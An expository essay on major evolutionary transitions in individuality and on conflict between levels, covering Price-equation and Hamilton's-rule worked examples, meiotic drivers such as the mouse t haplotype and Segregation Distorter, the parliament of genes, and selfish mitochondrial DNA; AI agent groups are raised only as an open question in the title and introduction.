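# Major evolutionary transitions as a precedent for conflict between nested levels of individuals, from genes and cells to AI organizations

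## How individuals come to be made of other individuals, and how conflict between levels is measured

In a major evolutionary transition, also called an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. The human body is the product of several successive transitions. Its genes probably descend from molecules that copied themselves separately. Each of its cells descends from a partnership between two kinds of microbe, and the body as a whole descends from single cells whose daughter cells stayed together after dividing. In ants, honeybees and termites, a further transition made whole animals parts of a colony.

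The parts kept multiplying inside the whole, and a part that multiplies faster than its neighbours can spread even if this harms the whole. Cancer is a familiar example. An account of these transitions therefore has to explain both how the parts came together and why they don't break up the whole again. Whether groups of AI agents can face a similar conflict is an open question, and the answer depends on what conflict between part and whole consists of in the cases biologists know best.

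### What changes in a transition

Two books opened the modern discussion. In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), the biologist Leo Buss noted that animals almost always set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, and often die of cancer, while plants almost never set such cells aside and seldom die of cancer. He attributed both patterns to conflicts between genetically different cell lines in the same body. He argued that bodies became individuals because those that kept their cell lines in check left more descendants.

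*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, took in the whole history of life. The book lists eight transitions:

- from replicating molecules to populations of molecules in compartments
- from separate replicators to chromosomes
- from RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes
- from simple cells such as bacteria to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and contain smaller bodies such as mitochondria
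- from asexual clones to sexual populations
- from single-celled to multicellular organisms
- from solitary animals to colonies with castes that do not reproduce
- from primate societies to human societies with language

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a transition in two ways that cover different sets of events. The first definition is a change in how organisms store and transmit information. The second is a change after which entities that could replicate independently can replicate only as part of a larger whole. Language meets only the first definition, since people who talk to each other still have children of their own. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) cites language as an example of why critics found that the original list of transitions lacked unity.

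Szathmáry has defended the double definition, arguing that new wholes often need new ways of passing on information. A body with many cell types, for instance, needs a way for liver cells to produce more liver cells, even though all its cells carry the same genes. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper with the same title as the 1995 book, the philosopher of science Samir Okasha accepts this link but recommends keeping only the second definition. That removes the genetic code, the switch from RNA to DNA, sex and language from the list. The remaining events are similar enough that a general theory of them might be possible, and most of the later literature has also moved toward this narrower definition.

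*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) turns the narrower definition into two tests. The parts must depend on each other so heavily that they can replicate only within the larger unit. They must also conflict so little that a biologist can treat the group as a single organism, adapted to maximize its own reproduction. Many cooperative groups fail at least one test.

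| Parts | Wholes that pass both tests | Groups that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Genomes | |
| Single cells of different species | Eukaryotic cells; plant cells with their photosynthetic plastids | |
| Single cells of one species | Animals, plants, fungi, red and brown algae | Slime moulds and *Pseudomonas* biofilms (both tests) |
| Animals of one species | Colonies of honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and higher termites | Social aphids (dependence); *Melipona* bees (conflict); humans (both tests) |
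| Organisms of different species | Aphids with their *Buchnera* bacteria; leaf-cutter ants with their fungi | Legumes with nitrogen-fixing bacteria; squid with luminous bacteria; animals with their gut microbes (both tests) |

The aphids and the *Melipona* bees fail for opposite reasons. Social aphids have little conflict, but the breeders can manage without their soldiers. *Melipona* bees cannot live apart but are still in conflict, so mutual dependence does not necessarily prevent conflict.

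A component counts as a part in this sense only if it corresponds to an organism that lives or once lived on its own, as mitochondria, cells and worker ants do. Okasha leaves tissues and organs out of the hierarchy that the transitions built because they never lived independently. A liver, for example, arose because cells in an existing body specialized.

Partial cooperation may be stable, so a cooperative group is not necessarily a transition under way. Multicellularity has evolved at least sixteen times, by a count that Okasha cites, but the most abundant organisms on Earth are still simple single cells, and the vast majority of their lineages have never undergone a transition. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, describe many intermediate arrangements that may not have the potential to go further. In a microbial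 biofilm, for example, the partners regularly separate and form new associations. No joint line of descent connects one biofilm to the next, so there is no lineage of whole biofilms for selection to act on.

### Unions of relatives and unions of unlike partners

In 1997, the biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, such as the cells of one body or the sisters in a colony. Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners, such as a host cell and the ancestor of its mitochondria. Wilmsen and Kost describe the fraternal route as staying together and the egalitarian one as coming together.

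Members stand to gain different things in the two cases. Relatives start out alike, so their first advantage has to come from numbers. A clump of cells is harder for a predator to eat, and its members can share the useful substances they secrete. Relatives divide labour later, whereas unlike partners can be specialists before they meet. West and colleagues mention marine flatworms that have no digestive tract and live on what the bacteria inside their cells provide.

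Groups of relatives and partnerships between species also differ in what keeps their members from exploiting one another. Among relatives it is relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance two parties are to share a gene. Clones score 1, full siblings in most animals 0.5, and strangers 0. A body cell that gives up its own reproduction loses nothing in genetic terms, because the egg or sperm that reproduces in its place carries the same genes. A bacterium and its host are not relatives, so their interests coincide only to the extent that both leave descendants by the same route. This happens when a host passes its bacteria on to its own offspring and the bacteria have no other way to reach new hosts. Even then, relatedness matters among the bacteria inside one host. If they belong to different strains, a strain that takes more and contributes less can profit from the help that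 the others give the host, whereas clones have no rival strain to exploit.

The historical record fits this reasoning. West and colleagues find that transitions within a species have happened only where offspring stayed with their parents and where reproduction was either asexual or by a pair that mated for life. Slime moulds instead form multicellular bodies by gathering separate cells together, and that method has only ever produced organisms that are multicellular part of the time.

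Whether egalitarian or fraternal transitions are more common depends on how strictly one counts. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, counts every symbiosis that benefits both sides as egalitarian and concludes that egalitarian transitions probably outnumber fraternal ones. The squid and legume symbioses in Koonin's count would fail the two tests above.

### Conflict, and what only looks like it

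Biologists define conflict in terms of inclusive fitness rather than hostility. Inclusive fitness combines an individual's effect on its own reproduction with its effect on the reproduction of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Two parties in a group are in potential conflict when the outcome that would most benefit one's inclusive fitness differs from the outcome that would most benefit the other's. The conflict becomes actual when it shows in behaviour such as fighting, cheating or egg-eating.

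Potential conflict can stay potential indefinitely. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke 2023) gives the example of ant, bee and wasp colonies whose queen has mated with several males. Each worker in such a colony has both full sisters and half-sisters among the young females, and her genes would gain if she raised her full sisters as the next queens. Workers do not act on this conflict of interests because they cannot effectively tell the two apart.

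Conflict suppression is anything that removes potential conflict or reduces the harm that actual conflict does to the group. Bourke measures that harm by the group's lost output.

Bourke also distinguishes conflict from trade-offs. A body has to divide its resources between staying alive and reproducing. Its cells are clones, apart from new mutations, so the same division is best for all of them. This is a trade-off, though some writers describe it as a conflict between the body's ordinary cells and its germ cells, the line that yields eggs and sperm. A tumour does conflict with the body, because the mutations that drive its growth are absent from the eggs and sperm, and what is best for the tumour's genes is no longer best for the body's.

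Researchers dispute whether conflict mattered at the very origin of transitions, chiefly in the case of insect colonies. They also differ in their wording about what happens once a transition is complete. Wilmsen and Kost write that natural selection then no longer acts on the parts individually, while Koonin writes that selection among the parts is partly suppressed but never eliminated. Koonin's version fits the facts better, because all organisms carry stretches of DNA that multiply within their host, and all have evolved ways of suppressing them.

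### Two questions about levels

Natural selection needs variation, differences in reproduction that go with the variation, and inheritance. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in 1970 that genes, cells and groups can in principle meet these conditions, just as whole animals can. For decades afterwards, the debate over "levels of selection" was about which of them actually do. In *Multilevel Selection and the Major Transitions in Evolution* (2005), Okasha called this the synchronic question, because it concerns the levels at which selection acts now in an existing hierarchy. The diachronic question is how the hierarchy arose, since the earliest living things had few, if any, levels.

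Keeping the questions apart prevents circular reasoning. Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure intact, and the philosopher David Hull defined an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole. Both definitions are useful for existing organisms, but the first replicators must have copied themselves badly, and the first many-celled bodies were probably loose clumps of daughter cells that had failed to separate. Accurate copying and cohesion are results of evolution, and Okasha argues that a theory meant to explain them should not assume them.

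The standard mathematics of levels addresses the synchronic question. It begins with groups already in place.

### The Price equation, with two groups of ten

In the early 1970s George Price found a way to divide any evolutionary change into two pieces. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes the result as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

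where z is any trait one can put a number on, w is the number of offspring, a bar marks an average and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E means the average over all parents. In words: the change in the average trait, multiplied by the average number of offspring, equals the tendency of those with more of the trait to leave more offspring, plus the average difference between parents and their offspring, with prolific parents counting for more.

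The second term includes anything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation. When the "parents" are whole groups, it also includes selection inside groups, because a group's descendants will differ from the original group if some members outreproduce others. The first term is then between-group selection (differences in reproduction among wholes), and the second is within-group selection (differences in reproduction among parts of the same whole).

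In a simple example, one group of ten individuals has eight cooperators and two defectors, and another has two cooperators and eight defectors. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, each defector in that group leaves 5 + 5p offspring and each cooperator leaves one fewer. Both types therefore leave more offspring in a more cooperative group. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
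|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring of each defector | 9 | 6 | |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 8 | 5 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 64 of 82 | 10 of 58 | 74 of 140 |
| Share of cooperators before | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Share of cooperators after | 0.780 | 0.172 | 0.529 |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because the groups produce different numbers of offspring. The first group produces 82 of the 140 offspring, and most of those 82 are cooperators.

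The Price equation measures each of the opposing effects. Members leave an average of 8.2 offspring in the first group and 5.8 in the second, or 7 overall. The first group is 1.2 above the overall average in offspring and 0.3 above average in its share of cooperators, while the second is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by 7 gives a between-group term of +0.0514. Inside the groups, the cooperators' share falls by 0.0195 in the first and by 0.0276 in the second. Multiplying each change by its group's average number of offspring gives −0.16 in both cases, and dividing by 7 gives a within-group term of −0.0229. The two terms add up to +0.0286, which is the rise in the cooperators' overall share from 0.500 to 0.529.

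The same example gives a general condition for cooperation to spread. A group's average output is 5 + 4p, so the between-group effect equals 4 times the variance in p between groups. The within-group effect equals −1 times the variance within groups, because a cooperator leaves one fewer offspring than the defectors in its group. Let F be the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. Cooperation spreads when 4F > 1 − F, or 5F > 1. In the example, the variance is 0.09 between groups and 0.16 within them, so F is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Cooperation spreads because 5F is 1.8.

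This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s to explain why animals help their kin. A costly act of help spreads when

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the recipients gain, and r is the relatedness between helper and recipients. In the example one extra cooperator raises p by a tenth, which gives each of the ten members half an offspring more, so B is 5. The cost C is 1. Put F in place of r and the rule reads 5F > 1. The substitution is legitimate because F and r measure the same thing, namely how much more alike two members of a group are than two individuals picked at random from the whole population. (A cooperator gets back a tenth of the help it gives, so F counts each member's relatedness to itself along with its relatedness to the other nine.)

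If the same ten cooperators and ten defectors are instead split evenly, with five of each in both groups, the groups are identical and F is 0. Each cooperator now leaves 6.5 offspring and each defector 7.5. The between-group term is zero, the within-group term is −0.0357, and the frequency of cooperators falls from 0.500 to 0.464. If all the cooperators are in one group and all the defectors in the other, as if each group were a clone, F is 1. Each cooperator then leaves 9 offspring and each defector 5. The within-group term is zero, the between-group term is +0.1429, and the frequency of cooperators rises from 0.500 to 0.643. The costs and benefits of cooperating are the same in all three cases, so the different outcomes result only from how the individuals are grouped.

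The result from a single generation can be misleading, though. Suppose the offspring stay in their parents' groups and the same rule applies to every later generation. The overall share of cooperators rises for five generations, to about 0.60, then falls towards zero. By then nearly everyone descends from the first group, so there is little difference left between groups for selection to act on, while defectors have been gaining within both groups throughout. Lasting cooperation needs some process that keeps making groups different from each other. One such process is a bottleneck, in which each new whole starts from one or a few parts, so its members are genetically alike and most of the variation lies between wholes.

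### Where the two pressures balance

Real traits are often matters of degree, and Frank has a small model for that case. Each individual competes with its groupmates at some intensity z between 0 and 1, and the group's average intensity is z_g. An individual's share of the group's output is z/z_g, so a more competitive individual gets more. But competition wastes resources, and the group's output is only 1 − z_g. Fitness is the product of the two:

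w = (z / z_g)(1 − z_g)

Selection within groups always favors more competition, while selection between groups always favors less. The two balance when r = (1 − r)(1 − z)/z, where r is relatedness and z is the intensity of competition, which gives z = 1 − r. Clones therefore do not compete. Groups with a relatedness of 0.5 compete at an intensity of 0.5 and waste half their potential output, and among unrelated members competition consumes nearly everything. Output at the balance point equals r, so in groups of low relatedness every individual is worse off than if all had held back, but none can do better by holding back alone.

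The balance also depends on how much a group's behaviour affects its output. If a shortage of space holds all groups to nearly the same output, a restrained group gains little from its restraint. When competition lowers output only a tenth as strongly as in the basic model, the intensity of competition at a relatedness of 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.91. The more rounds of selection take place within groups for each round between them, the more within-group selection prevails. A parasite that goes through many generations inside one host can evolve to kill that host, although its own line dies there too.

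### Kin selection and group selection

Kin selection explanations rely on relatedness, while multilevel or group selection explanations add up selection at several levels. Supporters of the two approaches disagreed for a long time. The worked example suggests why many biologists now regard them as different descriptions of the same change, since a measure of how alike groupmates are is also a measure of how much groups differ. For example, some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, which protects the bacteria around them. Koonin argues that only selection above the level of the single cell can plausibly explain such suicide, whichever description one prefers.

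Frank accepts the equivalence but finds kin selection easier to use for most real problems. When animals mate within one set of individuals and compete for food within another, no single division into groups captures everything that matters, but one can still follow each correlation separately. Frank also warns that relatedness, r, is a statistical quantity rather than a fact about family trees, although ancestry is usually a good guide to it. In simulations of primitive cells with several chromosomes each, larger mutations made the chromosomes inside a cell less alike and more competitive, even when the pattern of descent and the mutation rate stayed the same.

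Okasha is more reserved about the equivalence. Some of the proofs rest on approximations, such as the assumption that selection is weak, and a multilevel analysis requires groups to exist while a kin-selection analysis does not. A further, philosophical reservation is that even when two formulas predict the same change in gene frequencies, one may describe its causes better. When two unrelated microbes unite, for example, the advantage of combining different abilities in one group may explain more than relatedness does.

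A few biologists reject the kin-selection account more thoroughly. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *Evolution of eusociality*, deny that relatedness drove the evolution of eusocial colonies, which have a caste of workers. They point out that such colonies are rare, although vast numbers of species reproduce clonally or share the sex-determination system of ants and bees, which makes full sisters unusually closely related. This is evidence against the view that high relatedness is sufficient. It is weaker evidence against Hamilton's rule, in which relatedness multiplies the benefit of helping but doesn't create it. Even in the clonal version of the two groups of ten, cooperators would decline if the help each gave added less than the one offspring it gave up.

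## Genes and mitochondria that spread at the organism's expense

Genes were parts of a larger whole long before cells formed bodies or insects formed colonies. A mouse has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and each of its offspring receives one of the two, normally with equal probability. In the Price equation, a mouse with two different versions of a gene is a group of two whose members reproduce equally, so the within-group term is zero. Either version can then spread only if the mice that carry it leave more offspring.

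This equality depends on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and some stretches of DNA disrupt the equality. In meiotic drive, a gene or a block of neighbouring genes, called a driver, gets into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm. Biologists call such DNA selfish, meaning only that it spreads without helping the organism. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe drivers in plants, fungi, insects and mammals, and expect many more exist because a driver is hard to notice unless it changes something visible, such as the sex ratio.

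Drive works differently in eggs and sperm. Meiosis in a female yields four products, of which only one becomes the egg, so a chromosome gains if it reaches the egg more than half the time. One version of maize chromosome 10 has extra blocks of DNA that the cell's machinery pulls to the poles ahead of the rest, and carriers pass it through the egg to 70 to 83% of offspring. In a male, all four products can become sperm, and a driver gains by disabling the sperm that lack it.

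### The t haplotype in mice

The t haplotype is a variant of about a third of mouse chromosome 17. A male with one t chromosome and one normal chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm with each, yet 90 to 100% of his offspring inherit the t. Females pass it on to the usual half of their offspring.

The males' bias comes from a poison and an antidote that act at different times. At least four genes on the t haplotype, the distorters, are active before the paired chromosomes separate, so their products, the poison, reach all of the male's developing sperm. There they upset the control of SMOK, an enzyme that regulates the beating of the sperm's tail. Another gene on the t haplotype, the responder, makes the antidote, an altered form of SMOK that partly corrects the fault. The responder becomes active late. Although bridges of cytoplasm still connect the developing sperm, its product stays inside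 the sperm that carry the gene, so only t sperm get the antidote. The normal sperm beat vigorously without moving forward, according to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* notes that t sperm swim no better than sperm from a male without the t haplotype.

The system works only if the distorters and the responder stay together. A chromosome with the distorters but without the responder would disable the sperm that carried it. Paired chromosomes normally swap segments during meiosis, which would soon produce such combinations, but the t haplotype contains five inversions (segments in reverse order) that prevent the swapping. The lack of swapping also makes harmful mutations harder to lose, and most t haplotypes have picked up at least one that kills any embryo with two copies.

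### A driver that is lethal in two copies

A simple model shows how far a driver like this can spread. Suppose that carriers of one copy are healthy and pass the driver on with probability k, in both sexes, and that embryos with two copies die. Let q be the driver's frequency among eggs and sperm. If these meet at random, a fraction q² of embryos have two copies and die, and 2q(1 − q) have one copy. Carriers then make up 2q(1 − q)/(1 − q²) of the survivors, which simplifies to 2q/(1 + q). Since each carrier transmits the driver with probability k, its frequency in the next generation is

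q′ = 2kq / (1 + q)

While the driver is rare, 1 + q is close to 1, so its frequency grows by a factor of nearly 2k per generation. The driver spreads if k is above one half. Growth stops when 1 + q = 2k, so the frequency settles at q = 2k − 1.

With k = 0.9, the driver's frequency rises from 0.01 to 0.66 in ten generations and settles at 0.80. At that frequency, 64% of all embryos die in every generation for as long as the driver remains active. Selection between organisms and selection within them are both still strong at this equilibrium. Each generation, embryo deaths cut the driver's frequency from 0.80 to 0.44, and drive in the surviving carriers brings it back to 0.80.

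The numbers differ when drive occurs only in males, as in mice. If H is the share of adults that carry the driver, the driver's frequency is kH in sperm and H/2 in eggs. H stays constant across generations when it equals 1 − √(1/k − 1), and at that value a fraction kH²/2 of embryos die.

| Chance of passing on the driver (k) | Embryos that die, drive in both sexes | Embryos that die, drive in males only | Adult carriers, drive in males only |
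|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 4% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 20% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The bottom row matters in practice to people who want to engineer drivers against disease-carrying insects. *Lethal gene drive selects inbreeding* gives the same two outcomes for a perfect driver: extinction if it drives in both sexes, and loss of half the population's fecundity if it drives in one.

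The model predicts litter loss in real mice well, but its predicted share of carriers is much too high. When both parents carry the t haplotype and k is 0.9 in the father, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45% of the litter. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a loss of about 40%, from seven pups to four. The model predicts that two-thirds of adults are carriers, while Presgraves and colleagues give a range of 0 to about 30% in wild populations.

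One reason may be that female mice often mate with several males. The driver disables half of a male carrier's sperm, so he does badly when they compete with another male's. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* attributes the driver's poor success in one population to this competition. Mating with more than one male also protects a female carrier's litter, because fewer of her embryos will have two copies of the driver. Yet the 682 litters in that study showed no sign that selection was making multiple mating more common, though there may have been too few matings between carriers to detect it.

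### The parliament of genes

Multiple mating limits the t haplotype without changing how it works. A mutation elsewhere in the genome could switch a driver off, and nearly every other gene would benefit. The exceptions are genes close to the driver on the same chromosome, which are inherited with it and share its advantage. Genes on other chromosomes get into half of the eggs and sperm whether or not the driver is active, but they lose copies whenever it kills embryos or sperm.

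The benefit of restoring fair inheritance can be large. In the model with drive in both sexes and k = 0.9, a carrier loses 72% of its embryos, because 90% of its eggs or sperm contain the driver and 80% of the eggs or sperm they fuse with contain it too. If an unlinked mutation restores fair inheritance in that carrier, the loss falls to 40%, so the share of embryos that survive rises from 28% to 60%. Half of the survivors inherit the mutation.

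The biologist Egbert Leigh built a general argument on this asymmetry. He called it the "parliament of genes", a phrase the University of Oxford traces to his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. The genes that gain from a distortion are usually a small minority, which Leigh called a cabal. All the other genes do better without the distortion, and there are so many of them that a mutation that suppresses the cabal is likely to arise in one of them. The genes don't need to coordinate, because each suppressing mutation spreads by benefiting itself.

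Segregation Distorter (SD) is a well-studied driver in fruit flies. Its main component is a shortened duplicate of a gene for a protein that helps control traffic into and out of the cell nucleus. The protein it makes disrupts DNA packing in sperm whose chromosome has a long run of a repeated sequence called *Responder*. Only chromosomes with more than about a hundred repeats are vulnerable, and SD chromosomes are not. Males can pass SD to nearly all their offspring, yet fewer than 10% of the chromosomes in any wild population carry it.

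Flies could have escaped SD by losing the repeats or by acquiring suppressors. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) looked for both in 90 inbred strains from a population in North Carolina. Only two strains had so few repeats that they were probably immune. The researchers crossed each strain with flies carrying a strong SD chromosome, then bred from the sons and counted how many of the grandchildren inherited SD. Without a suppressor, all of them would. In 74 of the other 88 strains (84%), fewer than 90% of the grandchildren inherited it, which the researchers took as evidence of suppression. (Their abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90.) When the sons' X chromosome came instead from a stock without suppressors, only 51 strains still resisted SD, so many of the suppressors must lie on the X.

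Chang and colleagues then traced one strong suppressor to a stretch of the X containing 88 genes. Males with SD and this suppressor had an average of 225 offspring, against 104 for males with SD alone. Leigh's argument requires such an advantage, and this one is large enough to spread a suppressor quickly wherever SD is common. But SD may not be the reason for every suppressor. Some Texas populations without SD also have suppressors at high frequency, and disrupting any of many different genes can weaken SD, so part of the resistance may have existed already.

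### How much distortion remains

Some selfish genes spread by changing a trait of the organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* prevents sperm with a Y chromosome from maturing, so more than 80% of the male's offspring are daughters. This helps the X spread, because fathers pass it only to daughters. Genes on most other chromosomes do best with a more even sex ratio, since sons have more offspring than daughters when males are scarce. Biologists rarely see the bias because most flies have a suppressor gene, *Nmy*. It arose as a copy of *Dox* and produces small RNA molecules that lead the cell to destroy the RNA made from *Dox*.

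Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled conflicts of this sort. A distorter in their model shifts some trait away from the value that is best for the organism and gains in transmission by doing so. The shift costs the organism a fraction c_trait of its offspring. Silencing the distorter has a cost too, c_sup, which does not depend on how strong the distorter is. A suppressor spreads when

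c_sup < c_trait

A weak distorter can therefore persist because suppressing it would harm the organism more than the distorter does, while a strong one disappears because it causes a suppressor to spread. In one numerical example, the suppressor reduces the organism's number of offspring by 15%, an unrealistically high figure that makes the threshold easy to see. The strongest distorter that escapes suppression then also reduces the number of offspring by 15%, and it reaches about 63% of a carrier's offspring instead of half. Silencing by small RNAs, as in *Nmy*, probably has almost no effect on the number of offspring, in which case only distorters with trivial effects would escape.

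Weak distorters tend to evolve to be stronger, because a mutant that distorts the trait slightly more usually gains more in transmission than it loses from its carrier having fewer offspring. This continues until they are strong enough for a suppressor to spread.

This still leaves the time before a suppressor appears. Let θ be the fraction of genes in the cabal, γ the number of genes in the genome, and ρ_D and ρ_S the rates per gene at which new distorters and new suppressors arise. A distorter appears every 1/(θγρ_D) generations, and its suppressor follows after another 1/((1 − θ)γρ_S). Dividing the delay by the interval gives the fraction of the time that a distorter is active. If each distorter shifts the trait by an amount d, the long-run average shift is

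d × θρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

The average distortion depends on what share of the genes belong to the cabal, the genes that gain from the distortion, and not on the size of the genome or the overall mutation rate. Scott and West estimate that the genes that gain when a woman produces more daughters, those on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, make up about 4% of her genes. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion is 4% of what it would be without suppression. For the Y chromosome of a fruit fly, which has about 0.1% of the genes, it is 0.1%.

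The result helps to explain why biologists can usually treat an animal as if all its genes had the same interest. Scott and West exclude drivers such as SD, which gain by disabling rival sperm and have nothing to gain from any change in the organism's traits. Their model also assumes that suppressors arise readily, and the t haplotype is a reason to doubt that. It is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old and occurs in all four subspecies of house mouse, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, but Presgraves and colleagues list it among the drivers for which extensive searches have found no established suppressor. Thousands of genes may share an interest in suppressing a driver, but this evidently has no effect until one of them mutates in a suitable way. Presgraves and colleagues don't know why some drivers readily give rise to suppressors and others do not.

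### Why mitochondria usually come from one parent

Mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, had independent ancestors in a more obvious sense than genes did, since they descend from free-living bacteria. They still have a small genome of their own. A cell contains many copies of this genome, which can replicate at any time in the cell's life, and no process like meiosis gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on. A variant that replicates faster than the others can therefore take over a cell even if it no longer helps supply the cell's energy. Many such variants are ordinary mitochondrial genomes with a large piece missing.

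In most animals and plants, only the mother passes on mitochondria. This reduces competition among them in two ways. First, mitochondria from two unrelated parents do not meet in one cell. Those within a cell are therefore nearly clones, with a relatedness close to 1, so selection within the cell has little variation to act on. Second, a harmful variant stays in the female line where it arose, because mating cannot spread it to healthy lines. If its carriers have fewer daughters, the variant declines with them.

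It is less certain that inheritance from one parent evolved because of these benefits. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* reports that earlier models based on these benefits could not show it replacing inheritance from both parents under realistic assumptions. The paper instead proposes that it evolved because having a mixture of mitochondria in one cell is harmful in itself.

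Baker's yeast shows what can happen when both parent cells contribute mitochondria. Yeast can live by fermentation when its mitochondria fail, though it grows slowly and forms small colonies called petites. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* (Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues, 2025) reports crosses between a normal strain and 22 petite strains, each with a different deletion in its mitochondrial DNA. Depending on the petite strain, between 19% and 90% of the offspring could not grow on glycerol, which yeast can use only with working mitochondria. In an extreme strain from earlier work, which retained only a tiny fragment of the mitochondrial genome, the figure was 99%.

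Part of the explanation may be that petite cells contain more copies of their defective DNA and so contribute more of it to the offspring. The defective DNA may also replicate faster once normal and defective DNA are in the same cell. Simulations by Kashko and colleagues suggest that both effects contribute. Over many generations, petites can spread through a whole population. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* describes laboratory populations that began with normal cells and in which petites spread when unrelated cells mated.

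### One deletion measured at two levels

Selection within cells can also favour defective mitochondria in animals with maternal inheritance, because new mutations arise within a single maternal line. Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) studied the mitochondrial deletion *uaDf5* in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*. The deletion affects four genes for proteins and seven for RNA molecules that help assemble proteins. Worms that carry it also have normal mitochondrial genomes, but they consume less oxygen, develop more slowly and have fewer offspring.

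The experimenters separated the two levels of selection by changing which worms could compete. To measure selection within worms, they kept 30 families apart and compared each parent with its offspring at three stages of life. The deletion made up a smaller share of mitochondrial DNA in embryos than in their parents, but its share rose as the offspring grew and by adulthood was higher, on average, than in the parents. This gain was smaller when the parent's share was higher, and it disappeared when the parent's share reached around 75 to 80%.

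To measure selection between worms, researchers kept carriers of the mitochondrial deletion and normal worms together on the same plates, in eight lines, for ten generations. Control lines contained only carriers. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight mixed lines, while in the control lines the deletion stayed near 60% of mitochondrial DNA. Dividing the deletion's frequency in the mixed lines by its frequency in the controls removed the effect of changes within individual worms, and a clear decline remained.

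Gitschlag and colleagues propose that the two forces balance at about 60%, which would explain why the deletion has persisted in laboratory stocks for many generations. The mixed lines show that this persistence depends heavily on the absence of normal worms. Normal worms cannot acquire the deletion from their neighbours, so when they compete with carriers, the deletion's advantage inside carriers does not prevent its decline.

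The deletion's spread also depends on the worm's nutrition. The extra copies of the deletion add to the normal genomes rather than replacing them, so they require surplus nutrients. When the experimenters diluted the worms' food a hundredfold, the deletion's share no longer rose between embryo and adult.

In a related worm, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, whether similar deletions spread depends on population size. *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies* reports that they could spread in lines with one worm per generation, where new, shorter versions sometimes displaced the old ones, but that selection could eliminate them in populations of a thousand. One worm per generation is the narrowest possible bottleneck, which should favour cooperation, but only if many organisms then compete. In these lines, each worm had no competitors.

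### Mitochondria against male function

Offspring inherit their mitochondria from their mothers, so a male's mitochondria leave no descendants. The harm a mitochondrial gene does to males therefore has almost no effect on whether selection favors it. A variant that makes males sterile can spread if it gives females even a slight advantage, and one that has no effect on females can become common by chance. Biologists call this the mother's curse. According to *A battle for transmission*, most of the research concerns plants, but there are also cases in *Drosophila* and in a human population in Canada.

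Plants are especially prone to this conflict because most of them produce pollen and seeds on the same individual. In cytoplasmic male sterility, a mitochondrial gene prevents the plant from making working pollen, and the plant can put the resources it saves into seeds. Suppose a sterile plant sets a fraction s more seeds than a normal one. Mitochondria are inherited only through seeds, so sterility benefits a mitochondrial gene whenever s is above 0. A nuclear gene normally leaves as many copies through pollen as through seeds, since every seed has a father as well as a mother. In a sterile plant it loses all the copies it would have left through pollen, so it benefits only if the number of seeds more than doubles (s above 1). When s is between 0 and 1, sterility benefits the mitochondrial gene and harms the nuclear genes in the same plant.

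Many plant species have populations in which some plants are female and the rest produce both pollen and seeds. Clark, Howe and colleagues (2012) note in *Selfish Little Circles* that researchers have linked the male sterility to selfish mitochondrial DNA in many of these species. Many plants also have nuclear restorer genes, which bring back the pollen. Several of these restorers encode proteins that attach to the RNA from the mitochondrial sterility gene and keep the cell from making that gene's product, much as *Nmy* blocks *Dox*. Selection for restorers strengthens as sterility spreads, because when few plants make pollen, each one that does fathers many seeds. If a restorer reaches every plant in a population, the sterility gene remains but has no visible effect until someone crosses one of these plants with a plant that lacks the restorer.

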